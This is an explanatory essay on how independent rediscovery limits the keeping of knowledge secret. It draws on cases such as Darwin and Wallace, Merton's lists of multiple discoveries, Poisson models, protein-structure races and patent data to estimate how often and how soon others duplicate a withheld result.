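# Independent rediscovery as a limit on keeping knowledge secret

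## What is independent rediscovery, and why does it matter for secrecy?

Independent rediscovery happens when someone reaches a result that another person or group already has, without access to the first discoverer's account of it. It is mainly a subject in the history and sociology of science, but it matters for secrecy because someone who keeps a result private controls only their own record of it. Other people, who may be working on the same problem, can usually still use the observations, instruments and earlier ideas that led to the result.

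Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection is the familiar example of independent rediscovery. Darwin opened his first notebook on the origin of species in 1837, wrote a sketch of the theory in 1842 and expanded it in 1844. His friend the botanist Joseph Hooker read the longer version, but Darwin published neither. In April 1856 the geologist Charles Lyell warned him that someone else might publish the theory first. On 1 May 1857 Darwin wrote to Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist then collecting in the Malay archipelago, that he had "a distinct & tangible idea" about variation in nature, but that he could not explain it in a letter and did not expect to go to press for two years. In the first half of 1858 Wallace posted him a manuscript that set out the same theory. Darwin wrote to Lyell on 18 June 1858 that if Wallace had owned the 1842 sketch "he could not have made a better short abstract".

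The evidence suggests that Wallace had no access to Darwin's account. Darwin wrote to Lyell again on 25 June 1858 that he did not believe Wallace had taken his views from anything in Darwin's letters to him. A letter that Wallace wrote to a friend in January 1858, quoted by the editors of Darwin's correspondence, is better evidence. In it, Wallace guessed that Darwin's coming book might save him the trouble of writing more on his own hypothesis, or might reach a different conclusion. He would not have needed to guess if he had known Darwin's mechanism. He did know that a respected naturalist had worked on the question for twenty years and thought he had an answer, which may have encouraged him a little. But he had published his own paper on how new species appear in 1855, before the two men corresponded.

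Lyell and Hooker presented Darwin and Wallace's joint paper, *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties*, to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858, less than two weeks after Darwin's letter of 18 June. Darwin conceded in a letter to Lyell on 26 June that he was moved to publish because he privately knew Wallace was working on the same subject.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called a discovery a "multiple" if two or more people or groups made it independently. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group has made. Secrecy can therefore make a multiple look like a singleton. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many results that remained unknown after his death, and *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work,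 notes that other scientists made the same discoveries again. Until somebody reads the first discoverer's papers, the later discoverer appears to be the only one. The academics who published public-key cryptography appeared for years to be its only discoverers, because the British intelligence agency GCHQ had found it earlier but kept it secret.

A withheld discovery is a result that its discoverer knows and does not publish, for whatever reason. Darwin's theory qualifies, although his reasons had nothing to do with national security or profit. The time to rediscovery runs from the withheld discovery to the first independent discovery of the same thing. For Darwin, it was about sixteen years, counting from his 1842 sketch. Counting from his first notebook, in 1837, would give about twenty-one years, but the sketch is the safer starting point because in 1837 he had a question and not yet a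 written theory. Few withheld discoveries have such well-dated papers, and many published intervals depend on a similar choice of starting point.

### How others come to hold the same knowledge

Independent rediscovery is one of five ways an outsider can obtain a withheld result. They differ in what the outsider needs from the holder.

| Route | What the outsider starts from | What the holder can do about it |
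|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Generally available knowledge and their own work | Nothing, by way of security |
| Rediscovery helped by a hint | The same, plus partial information, such as the news that a solution exists or how well it performs | Suppress the hint, often by not using or announcing the result; unaided rediscovery remains possible |
| Leak or theft | The holder's own account, through an insider, a spy or an accident | Restrict access, vet staff, secure the files |
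| Reverse engineering | A specimen of the product, from which to work back to the method | Keep the product out of other hands |
| Copying a product's outputs | A large sample of what the product does | Limit who can use it, and how much |

Confusing these routes can lead to badly wrong estimates. The US Supreme Court case *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) concerned a synthetic crystal for detecting radiation. Harshaw Chemical began research on such crystals in 1949 and spent more than a million dollars before it could grow one 17 inches across, in 1966. Bicron, a rival formed in August 1969, had a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Former Harshaw employees had formed or joined Bicron, and the lower courts found that they had appropriated Harshaw's secret processes. Bicron's eight months therefore reflect leaked knowledge and can't be used to estimate how long an independent team would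 have needed.

Trade secret law gives the holder a remedy against theft and breach of confidence, but none against discovery by "independent invention, accidental disclosure, or by so-called reverse engineering", as the Supreme Court put it. The law thus separates fair means from unfair ones, but for understanding the limits of secrecy it is more useful to separate people who need something from the holder from people who do not. A thief needs a way in, and a reverse engineer needs a specimen. A firm that wants to imitate a rival's translation program by collecting thousands of its translations needs access to the program. The holder can refuse all of these, although refusing may cost a great deal of money, since a company may have to stop selling a product to keep it from reverse engineers. Someone who makes the discovery from generally available knowledge needs nothing that the holder could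 refuse, so better locks, vetting and contracts do not make independent rediscovery any harder.

Hints are a less clear-cut case, since the holder has some control over them. The best early account comes from Galileo, in *The Assayer* (1623). He was in Venice when he heard that a Fleming had presented Count Maurice of Nassau with a glass that made distant objects look near. Without a drawing or specimen, he went home to Padua, solved the problem on the first night and built a telescope the next day. By his account, he reasoned by elimination. A single lens would not work, because a concave one shrinks objects, a convex one enlarges but blurs them, and a flat one does nothing. Adding a flat glass to either of the others would not help, which left a convex lens with a concave one.

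Galileo's critics replied that knowing a telescope was possible had made it much easier to invent. Galileo conceded that the news had prompted him to take up a problem he might otherwise never have considered, but he denied that it had made the solution any easier. Everybody had heard that Archytas's flying dove and Archimedes' burning mirror existed, he argued, and this had not taught anyone to build them. He was defending his own credit, so his denial deserves some caution. But his concession is enough to show that a hint can affect timing. Even if it only directs a capable person's attention to a problem, it can bring the rediscovery forward by years, or cause one that would not have happened.

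A holder can try to suppress hints, but using a result tends to create them. The Supreme Court observed that once an invention goes into public use, competitors learn that a solution exists and may try harder to find it. Once they have the hint, they do the remaining work themselves, beyond the reach of the holder's security. Like unaided rediscovery, hinted rediscovery is therefore a limit that better security cannot remove, though careful holders can sometimes weaken it.

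### Rediscovery of work already in print

Many rediscoveries involve no secret, because the first discoverer published and the second did not read the publication. Merton compared such a publication to a signal that is lost in the noise of a large information system and has to be sent again. The physicists Simkin and Roychowdhury traced two clusters of these cases in detail in *Re-inventing Willis*.

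One cluster concerns branching processes, which are models of a population in which each member independently leaves a random number of successors. The classic question is whether a family name will die out. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a man has no sons, one son or two. The chance x that his line eventually ends must satisfy

x = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x²

because the line ends if he has no sons, or if the line of every son he has ends. The value x = 1 always solves this equation. When the average number of sons is above one there is also a smaller solution, and the smaller one is correct. With p₀ = ¼, p₁ = ¼ and p₂ = ½ the average is 1.25, the solutions are 1 and ½, and half of such lines survive indefinitely.

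Irénée-Jules Bienaymé stated the result for families in 1845, and in 1847 Antoine Augustin Cournot published a correct solution for a gambler who stakes all his winnings on new tickets, which is the same problem. Francis Galton posed it again in 1873, and his collaborator Henry Watson, who found only the solution x = 1, wrongly concluded that every family must die out. Ronald Fisher derived the theory afresh in 1922 for the spread of a mutant gene. In a later book he cited Galton on the extinction of families, but from a different work. The Danish mathematicians Agner Erlang and Johan Steffensen reinvented the problem and its correct solution in 1929 and 1930. Others reinvented it for electron multipliers (1938), polymers (1941) and, at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in 1944, neutron chain reactions.

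The other cluster concerns power laws, distributions in which a few items are very large and most are small. In 1925 Udny Yule explained why the number of species in a biological genus follows one. In his model, species multiply at rate s within each genus, and new genera appear at rate g. The size of a genus grows exponentially with its age, while the number of genera falls exponentially with age. Together these make the share of genera with n species fall roughly as n to the power −(1 + g/s). Enrico Fermi arrived at the same mechanism in 1949 for the energies of cosmic rays, and Bernardo Huberman and Lada Adamic did so in 1999 for the sizes of websites. In 1955 Herbert Simon built a closely related model of word frequencies, in which the more often a word has been used, the more likely it is to come next. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reinvented Simon's model in 1999 for links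 on the web, calling it "preferential attachment".

Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge that Simkin himself helped to predict a magnetic effect in a type of ultracold gas that another physicist had already described in 1982. However, they gathered these cases because the reinventions were so striking, so their collection cannot show how often published results are rediscovered.

The dates also can't be applied directly to secrets. A researcher who needs a published result can look it up, and some did. The statistician I. J. Good, for instance, cited Galton and Watson in 1949. People like him don't appear in a list of reinventors, although some could have done the derivation alone, so the list understates how many people were capable of it. The list is also biased in the other direction, because published ideas spread through textbooks and conversation, and a reinventor may have absorbed part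 of one without remembering where. The cases do show that several people, starting from surnames, genes, electrons and neutrons, could each produce the same mathematics when they had a use for it.

### Likelihood, timing and delay

Anyone who wants to rely on secrecy needs to know how likely an outsider is to make the same discovery, and how soon. The likelihood does not determine the timing. In retrospect, the rediscovery of branching processes seems inevitable, yet a quarter of a century passed between Cournot's solution and Galton's question. Another result might have only an even chance of rediscovery, with nearly all of that chance falling in the first year, while a competitor is working on the same problem. Later models combine both quantities in a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that rediscovery happens, given that it has not happened yet.

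Citing Merton and earlier sociologists, the Supreme Court wrote that an invention whose owner kept it completely secret would with high probability "be soon independently developed". Merton was more careful. He held that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when it is ripe, meaning that the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough investigators are working on the problem. But he pointed out that the historical record usually leaves out those who tried and failed, so nobody knew how many scientists, of what ability, it took to make a solution probable within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number far enough, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

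These uncertainties determine whether secrecy prevents others from having knowledge for the whole period that matters or only delays when they get it. In June 1945, American scientists argued in the *Franck Report* that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American work "within a few years", whatever the United States concealed. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) considered the technical information that the United States would have to reveal in negotiating international control. It estimated that disclosure might save as much as a year for a nation otherwise able to build atomic weapons within five years. If disclosure saved the full year, a nation that needed five years without the information would have the weapon after four years with it. Secrecy would then be enough to prevent that nation from having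 the weapon during a danger that lasted four and a half years, such as the time needed to finish negotiating a treaty. If the danger lasted for decades, the same secrecy would only delay the weapon by a year.

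## Are most discoveries made more than once?

Since the 1920s, many sociologists of science have held that most discoveries are made more than once. If they are right, anyone who withholds a result should expect someone else to find it eventually. Francis Galton had already written in *English Men of Science* (1874) that few discoveries seemed to be wholly due to one man, and he mentioned the planet Neptune, which Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had both located by calculation. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that had each been made independently by more than one person. They leaned strongly towards the view that inventions are inevitable. Once a society has boats and steam engines, they thought, it will get steamboats, whoever builds the first one.

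In 1961, Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person or group. He had collected 264 multiples for close study. Of these, 179 had two discoverers (people or groups), 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, 8 had six, 1 had seven and 2 had nine. Merton concluded that singletons, discoveries made only once, were the exceptions that needed explaining.

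A list of multiple discoveries can't by itself show that most discoveries are made more than once, since most discoveries in the history books have one name attached. Merton argued that many of these would have been multiple discoveries if publication hadn't cut the other attempts short. A researcher who is halfway to a result and sees it in print usually drops the work, so the record shows only one discoverer. As evidence, Merton's 1963 paper described how scientists hide their early work and rush into print because they expect someone else to get there first. In the late 1820s, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon were already complaining that the thought of a competitor haunted men of science. American biologists later set up an information exchange partly to spare researchers the distress of finding, with a manuscript ready to send, that someone else had done the work.

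This behaviour shows that scientists fear being beaten, and they are probably good judges of the competition in their own fields. But it is little evidence about discoveries that nobody was racing to make. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a believer can describe any singleton as a multiple that publication cut short. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". Withheld discoveries are a better test than published ones, since nobody abandons a project because of a result they have never heard of. If Merton was right, others should rediscover secrets more often than the published record of multiples suggests.

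Merton thought that other people would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them, each finding a part. On this view, others would rediscover an exceptional person's secret work piece by piece, and a rival who had rediscovered one part would not necessarily be close to the rest.

### Were they the same discovery?

Critics object that the lists count different things as one. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that a general name such as "steamboat" or "telegraph" can cover inventions that differ in everything that made them work. Several engineers developed steam turbines in the late nineteenth century, but their machines extracted energy from steam in different ways, and the historian Edward Constant saw them as a family of related designs. The economist Don Patinkin proposed in 1983 that a person should get credit for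 a discovery only if it was the central message of their work. A passing remark, which historians recognise as important only because of someone else's later work, would not count.

Thomas Kuhn had raised the problem in 1959 for the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form while its total stays the same. He identified twelve "pioneers" between about 1830 and 1850. According to *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019), Kuhn found that only Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz had combined a general statement with quantitative applications. Four others, including Sadi Carnot, dealt only with the exchange of heat and work. The last four, including Michael Faraday, had no quantitative concept of energy. Kuhn therefore doubted that this was a simultaneous discovery and described it instead as the "rapid and often disorderly emergence"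 of the elements from which the theory was soon put together.

Colding and Joule both measured how much work produces a given amount of heat, but they came to the question differently. Colding, a Danish engineer, believed that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so could not perish. His teacher, Hans Christian Ørsted, advised him to get experimental evidence (Kragh 2009, *Conservation and controversy*). In 1843 Colding reported that the heat from friction was strictly proportional to the work expended, and in 1847 he calculated that 3.7 joules of work produced one calorie of heat. Joule, a brewer's son in Manchester, began by asking how much work an electric motor could do for the zinc it consumed. He used falling weights to turn a paddle wheel in a container of water. In 1845 he put the work needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit at 890 foot-pounds, or about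 4.8 joules per calorie (Bowler and Morus 2020, *The Conservation of Energy*). The modern value is about 4.2.

Both men had measured the same quantity, and each came within 15 per cent of the correct value. According to Kragh, Colding did not know of Joule's or Mayer's work in 1843. The exchange rate between heat and work therefore seems to have been discovered independently more than once.

In a lecture of 1856 Colding said that thinking feeds on the forces of nature, and that these forces must therefore be in continuous decline. His total stayed constant only if it included mental activity, so no modern physicist would accept his version of the general principle. It is also doubtful that many of the other pioneers worked independently. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper of July 2026, widened Kuhn's group to twenty and found that virtually all had contact with some of the others or knew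 of their relevant work. Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than historians had thought. So of the twelve people famously credited with the discovery, only a few worked independently, and they found only one part of the principle.

These objections matter more to historians than to someone with a secret to protect. A manufacturer with a secret turbine loses much of its advantage when a rival builds a different turbine that does the same job. An engineer who needed to convert heat into work could have used either Colding's number or Joule's, regardless of what either man believed about the soul. For many secrets, then, a second result should count as a rediscovery if it can replace the first in use. By that test, the old lists may even leave out some cases. The stricter test is right when only one particular fact will do, such as the combination to a safe.

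Mathematics is the easiest field in which to check whether two discoveries are the same, because theorems can be compared line by line. Whitty gives many examples of multiples. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, were published in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Johannes Kepler classified one family of tilings of the plane in 1619, and three other people did it again in 1887, 1905 and 1907. But Whitty also describes a 1998 proof about colouring graphs that depended on long, difficult methods which only a small, well-coordinated group knew how to use. He thought the chance of a simultaneous proof that year was very remote. So some multiples in mathematics really are the same discovery, but they are not equally likely for every theorem.

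### Apples and pickers

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered an explanation of multiples that needs very little theory. Suppose that a tree has 1,000 apples, and that 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up and choose one at random. Several people may choose the same apple. The apples stand for possible discoveries and the pickers for researchers. If the average number of pickers per apple is μ, the share of apples that exactly n people choose is very close to the Poisson distribution:

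P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

Here μ is 1, so about 37 per cent of the apples (1/e) are chosen by nobody, another 37 per cent by exactly one person, and the remaining 26 per cent by two or more. Out of 1,000 apples, about 264 are multiples. Merton's list happens to have 264 entries too, so the two can be compared directly.

| Number of finders | Apples out of 1,000 | Discoveries on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
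| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is good up to four finders. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted Poisson distributions to this and other lists from 1978 onwards, and argued that chance explained the pattern better than ripeness did. The ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries, which is μ/3 in a Poisson distribution with mean μ, illustrates his reasoning. If discoveries were nearly inevitable, with 95 per cent of them found by someone, μ would be about 3 and there would be as many threefold discoveries as twofold ones. Merton's list has 51 threefold discoveries and 179 twofold ones. A mean near 1 fits much better, and it implies that more than a third of the discoveries within reach are never made.

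In Price's model, 632 apples are picked, and 264 of them, or 42 per cent, have more than one picker. But each picker has a 63 per cent chance of sharing an apple with at least one of the 999 others. The second figure is higher because each shared apple counts once among the apples but has at least two pickers. Someone withholding a discovery is in the position of a picker, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

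The picture leaves out communication. Blindfolded pickers don't know when an apple has been taken, but scientists learn of each other's discoveries from journals. In 1983, Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a "contagious" Poisson model, in which each time a discovery is made, it becomes less likely to be made again because the news spreads. This weakens Simonton's argument against inevitability. Threefold discoveries might be rare because few people were able to make them, or because the third person heard about the first two and stopped. Both explanations fit the lists of multiple discoveries, but they have opposite implications for secrecy. If the third person stops because of the news, keeping the result secret would let them continue.

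### What a list of multiples leaves out

The first two rows of the table show the main difficulty with all such lists. Nobody can list the discoveries that no one has made, and Merton, like Ogburn and Thomas, did not try to count those with only one discoverer. Without that count, we can't calculate from these lists what share of discoveries were made more than once.

If there were 10,000 obscure discoveries besides the 1,000 apples, each of interest to only one person, Merton's list would be the same, but the share of multiples among discoveries actually made would fall from 42 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The Poisson model avoids this problem only by assuming that singletons and multiples come from the same process, so that the counts of multiples determine the counts missing from the list.

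Even with that assumption, the answer depends on how μ is chosen. Matching the ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries on Merton's list gives a μ of about 0.85, which means that 37 per cent of discoveries made are multiples. Matching the average number of discoverers per entry gives a μ of about 1.4 and a share of 54 per cent. The way compilers selected cases adds more uncertainty. They collected those that historians had noticed, often because of a quarrel over priority, and missed duplicates that were never published. Only a study that starts with a complete set of work and counts the duplicates in it can measure the share directly.

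### A test with citation data

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to get away from hand-made lists by using the citations between journal articles. They relied on the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. It sorts later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references (Nᵢ), those that cite both (Nⱼ), and those that cite only the references (Nₖ). The index is

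D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

and runs from −1 to 1. If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its references and 100 cite only the references, D is 60/200, or 0.3. That is high, since most papers score close to zero.

Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They found each paper's most-cited reference and treated papers that had displaced the same reference as multiples of one another. Large groups of multiples were far more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. They found the same pattern in Merton's list, in a collection of 1,434 multiples that they credit to Simonton, and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, where the similarity of the proteins showed that teams had been working on the same structure. For Merton's list, the pattern appears in the last row of the table, which has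 11 discoveries where the Poisson model predicts about one.

The simplest explanation for why a few discoveries are made many times is that some are easier to make than others. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible discoveries, half are made by 1.8 people on average and the other half by only 0.2. The overall mean is 1, but compared with a case where every discovery has a mean of 1, the expected number made by six or more people rises from under one to about five, and the number made by nobody rises from 368 to 492. Someone who makes one of the easier discoveries has an 83 per cent chance that somebody else makes it too, against 18 per cent for one of the harder ones. The average rate of rediscovery is therefore a poor guide to any particular secret, and its holder needs to know how many other people are looking for the same thing.

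Li and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, because a citation database, like Merton's data, has no record of discoveries that nobody made. Two papers can also displace the same reference without making the same discovery. For example, the most-cited reference in John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games is von Neumann and Morgenstern's broad book on game theory, and another paper could supersede a different part of it. Li and colleagues found that papers were in the same field as the reference they displaced 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent by chance, but a field could be as broad as molecular biology. The method also does not require independence, since a later paper that displaces the same reference may have been written with knowledge of the earlier one.

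The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) considers two papers that announce the same breakthrough and are always cited together. If the first paper cites the second, every later paper that cites the pair counts as citing both the first paper and one of its references. That single citation can lower the first paper's score from 1 to −1. Multiples whose discoverers acknowledge each other in print are among the best documented, and a cut-off of 0.2 would tend to exclude them.

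The discovery of DNA's structure shows how much these details matter. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper has a D of 0.88, and its most-cited reference is a paper by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey that proposed an incorrect triple helix. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, who published in the same volume of *Nature*, as having rejected the same model and independently proposed the double helix.

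Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA was not fully independent of Franklin's work. Watson had seen one of the X-ray photographs from Franklin's laboratory, and he and Crick had read a report containing her measurements, without her knowledge. Merton (1968) noted in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* that Watson's own memoir describes getting data from "sometimes reluctant, sometimes inadvertent collaborators". Franklin and Gosling refer to the Watson–Crick model in their published paper and say that their data are compatible with it.

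Franklin's drafts are better evidence. In one dated 17 March 1953, before she had seen Watson and Crick's model, she described a helix that probably had two chains, with the phosphates on the outside. She had not worked out how the bases pair across the middle, the feature that suggested how DNA copies itself. Had Watson and Crick kept their model to themselves, she or someone else would probably have worked out the full structure fairly soon. But Watson and Crick needed her data to build their model, so the two papers can't count as independent discoveries of the double helix.

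## How often is the same work duplicated when everything is counted?

The most direct estimates come from studies that start with a whole population of researchers, projects or patents and count the duplicates in it. Most find far less duplication than the lists of famous cases suggest. On an ordinary project, the chance that someone else reaches the same result first seems to be a few per cent. But the studies differ in which duplicates they can detect, and the most complete data give a higher rate.

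### What scientists report

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academic scientists in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974) reports that more than 60 per cent had lost a discovery at least once because another scientist published it first. Clancy's review *How common is independent discovery?* puts the figure at 63 per cent, and says this had happened to 16 per cent more than once. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average, which gives a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project.

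These answers agree only if the typical respondent had done about 40 projects, the number at which a 2.5 per cent risk per project gives a 63 per cent chance of being beaten at least once. If the typical respondent had done 20, the career figure would imply a risk of about 5 per cent per project. The 2.5 per cent estimate may be too low because it covers only current projects, which exclude work that scientists dropped after being beaten.

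### Protein structures

Structural biology has much better records. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, it releases the structure after a year. The archive therefore includes finished work that never reached a journal. Comparing the proteins' amino acid sequences reveals whether two teams worked out the same structure or a very similar one.

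Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which a second team had deposited its structure before the first team's became public. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited the same structure a week later. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June, while the Leiden paper was under review. The Leiden team then added a note that the position of the two proteins was "essentially identical with ours".

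Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 (about 5 per cent) were in such races. In all, 2.9 per cent of deposits lost a race because a rival's structure came out between the team's own deposit and release. Clancy mistakenly describes this figure as the share of proteins with more than one independent discoverer. Hill and Stein found another 1,778 cases in which the losing team had collected its X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure. Including them would roughly double the number of losing projects, although these teams could use the winner's structure to finish their own. Teams that gave up before depositing anything do not appear in the data, as Hill and Stein (2020) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper.

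Someone who wants to keep a discovery secret needs to know how often the first team has a rival close behind. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, kept only the first structure of each protein and found that in 7.7 per cent of 16,215 cases, another team had already deposited its own version when the first one came out. If the first team had withheld its structure, the archive would have released the other within a year. The rate is higher than the 5 per cent in the bigger sample largely because that sample includes many proteins that somebody had already solved, so there was no longer a race to be first. The 7.7 per cent is also a minimum, since it leaves out rivals who were still working.

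Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project and estimate the chance of losing the race before publication. The average answer was 27 per cent, but the actual figure for comparable projects in the archive was about 8 per cent. The respondents may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap, but the gap weakens Merton's argument that scientists' fear of being beaten shows how common multiples are. Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, compared Hagstrom's answers with those from a 1998 survey of mathematicians, physicists and experimental biologists. The share who were at least slightly concerned about being beaten on their current research had risen from 64 to 74 per cent. Because fear can differ so much from the actual risk, it is hard to tell whether duplication had also risen or scientists had just become more anxious.

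### Keywords, paired papers and patents

Clancy reviews several other attempts to count duplicates, which used less complete data. Painter and colleagues studied papers in evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. They looked for technical words that were new to the field and that later papers also used, because such words often mark ideas borrowed from another discipline. Of 3,488 new words, 197 (5.6 per cent) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy guesses the rate of independent discovery was closer to 2 or 3 per cent. A shared word is also weak evidence of a shared discovery, because two researchers may have picked it up at the same conference and used it for different purposes.

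Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that later papers often cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs. The paired papers had similar texts, and journals had often published them back to back, so many pairs are probably real multiples. They make up less than 0.1 per cent of the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, but most papers had no chance of being found. Each needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full. The pairs would account for about 0.7 per cent of eligible papers if one paper in ten met these conditions, and about 7 per cent if one in a hundred did. Like the older lists, Bikard's collection therefore can't show how common multiples are.

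The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two parties applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent. But an interference required both inventors to apply, and someone who found that a rival already had the patent would have had little reason to.

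Rejected applications reveal some of the duplicates that interferences miss. Cotropia and Schwartz examined 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Patent examiners cited about 14 per cent of them when rejecting applications filed in 2008–2017 as not new. Many applicants can overcome such a rejection by narrowing their claims. Using other data on application failure rates, Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections ended the application. This implies that up to 8 per cent of patents were reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on this number because some applicants had probably seen the earlier patent and tried to adapt it, while other people who could have made the invention searched the records first and never started.

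A change at the US patent office provides some direct evidence of the size of the second group. The office used to keep applications private until it granted a patent, but in 2000 it began publishing most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues found that earlier disclosure led to 5 to 15 per cent fewer applications that overlapped with pending ones. Publication therefore prevents some duplication, as Merton argued.

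| Data | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists, 1966 | Another scientist publishes first | About 2.5 per cent of projects |
| All protein deposits | A rival's structure comes out between deposit and release | 2.9 per cent |
| First structure of each protein | Another team has already deposited its own | 7.7 per cent |
| New words in evolutionary medicine | Two papers introduce the word in the same year | Up to 5.6 per cent |
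| Biomedical papers | Later papers often cite the two together | Under 0.1 per cent of all papers |
| US patent interferences | Two applicants dispute who invented first | 0.02 per cent |
| US novelty rejections | An earlier patent defeats a later application | Up to about 8 per cent in ten years |

### From one year to twenty

These studies mostly measure duplication over a few months or years, but a secret may have to last for decades. Clancy makes a rough estimate of the longer-term chance. He imagines a researcher whose project takes a year and who has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being beaten to it in that time. She drops the idea, and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays the same every year. If that yearly chance is p, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is

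(1 − p)²⁰

which is 67 per cent when p is 2 per cent and 54 per cent when it is 3 per cent. On these figures, an abandoned idea would more likely than not remain undiscovered for two decades. If the project takes two years and the 2 to 3 per cent covers both of them, the range rises to 74–82 per cent.

The starting rate may be too low, however. The 2.9 per cent in the protein data covers only the few months between deposit and release, so the yearly risk must be higher. A cautious yearly rate for the first structure of a protein would be 7.7 per cent, which leaves only a 20 per cent chance that nobody else finds the structure in 20 years. Protein structures may be unusually easy to duplicate, since each protein has one right answer and most teams use the same method to find it. Two people who start from the same question can much more easily produce different essays or economic models.

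Clancy points out that the yearly chance may also change. It could rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around a gap, or fall as they move on to other subjects. A constant rate is a reasonable starting point when the direction of change is unknown, but it could be badly wrong for any particular discovery.

He also warns that ideas differ in how likely others are to find them. Suppose that nine ideas in ten have a 1 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery and the tenth has a 16 per cent chance. If every idea instead had the average chance, 2.5 per cent, 60 per cent of them would go 20 years without being rediscovered. With the mixture, 74 per cent would, but each easily found idea would have only a 3 per cent chance of going that long.

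Wars and political divisions partly test the long-run estimate, because they cut groups of capable researchers off from each other. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, which suggests that the researchers moved to different problems instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

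The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran describe whole subfields that flourished in Moscow around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold but got much less attention in the United States. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he took it to a Soviet mathematician. Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. So a result can remain unknown to a large and able community for decades, at least when few of its members work in the area. But the isolation was incomplete, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the best Soviet results had American counterparts.

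### Important beforehand or only afterwards

If researchers can tell that a result would be important, more of them should look for it, and duplication should be more common. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how often other papers would cite each new protein structure. They used only information available before anyone solved the structure, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. More than 10 per cent of the structures with the highest predicted citations were in races, against less than 6 per cent of those with the lowest. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein varied how important hypothetical projects seemed, and scientists in several fields expected more competition for the more important ones.

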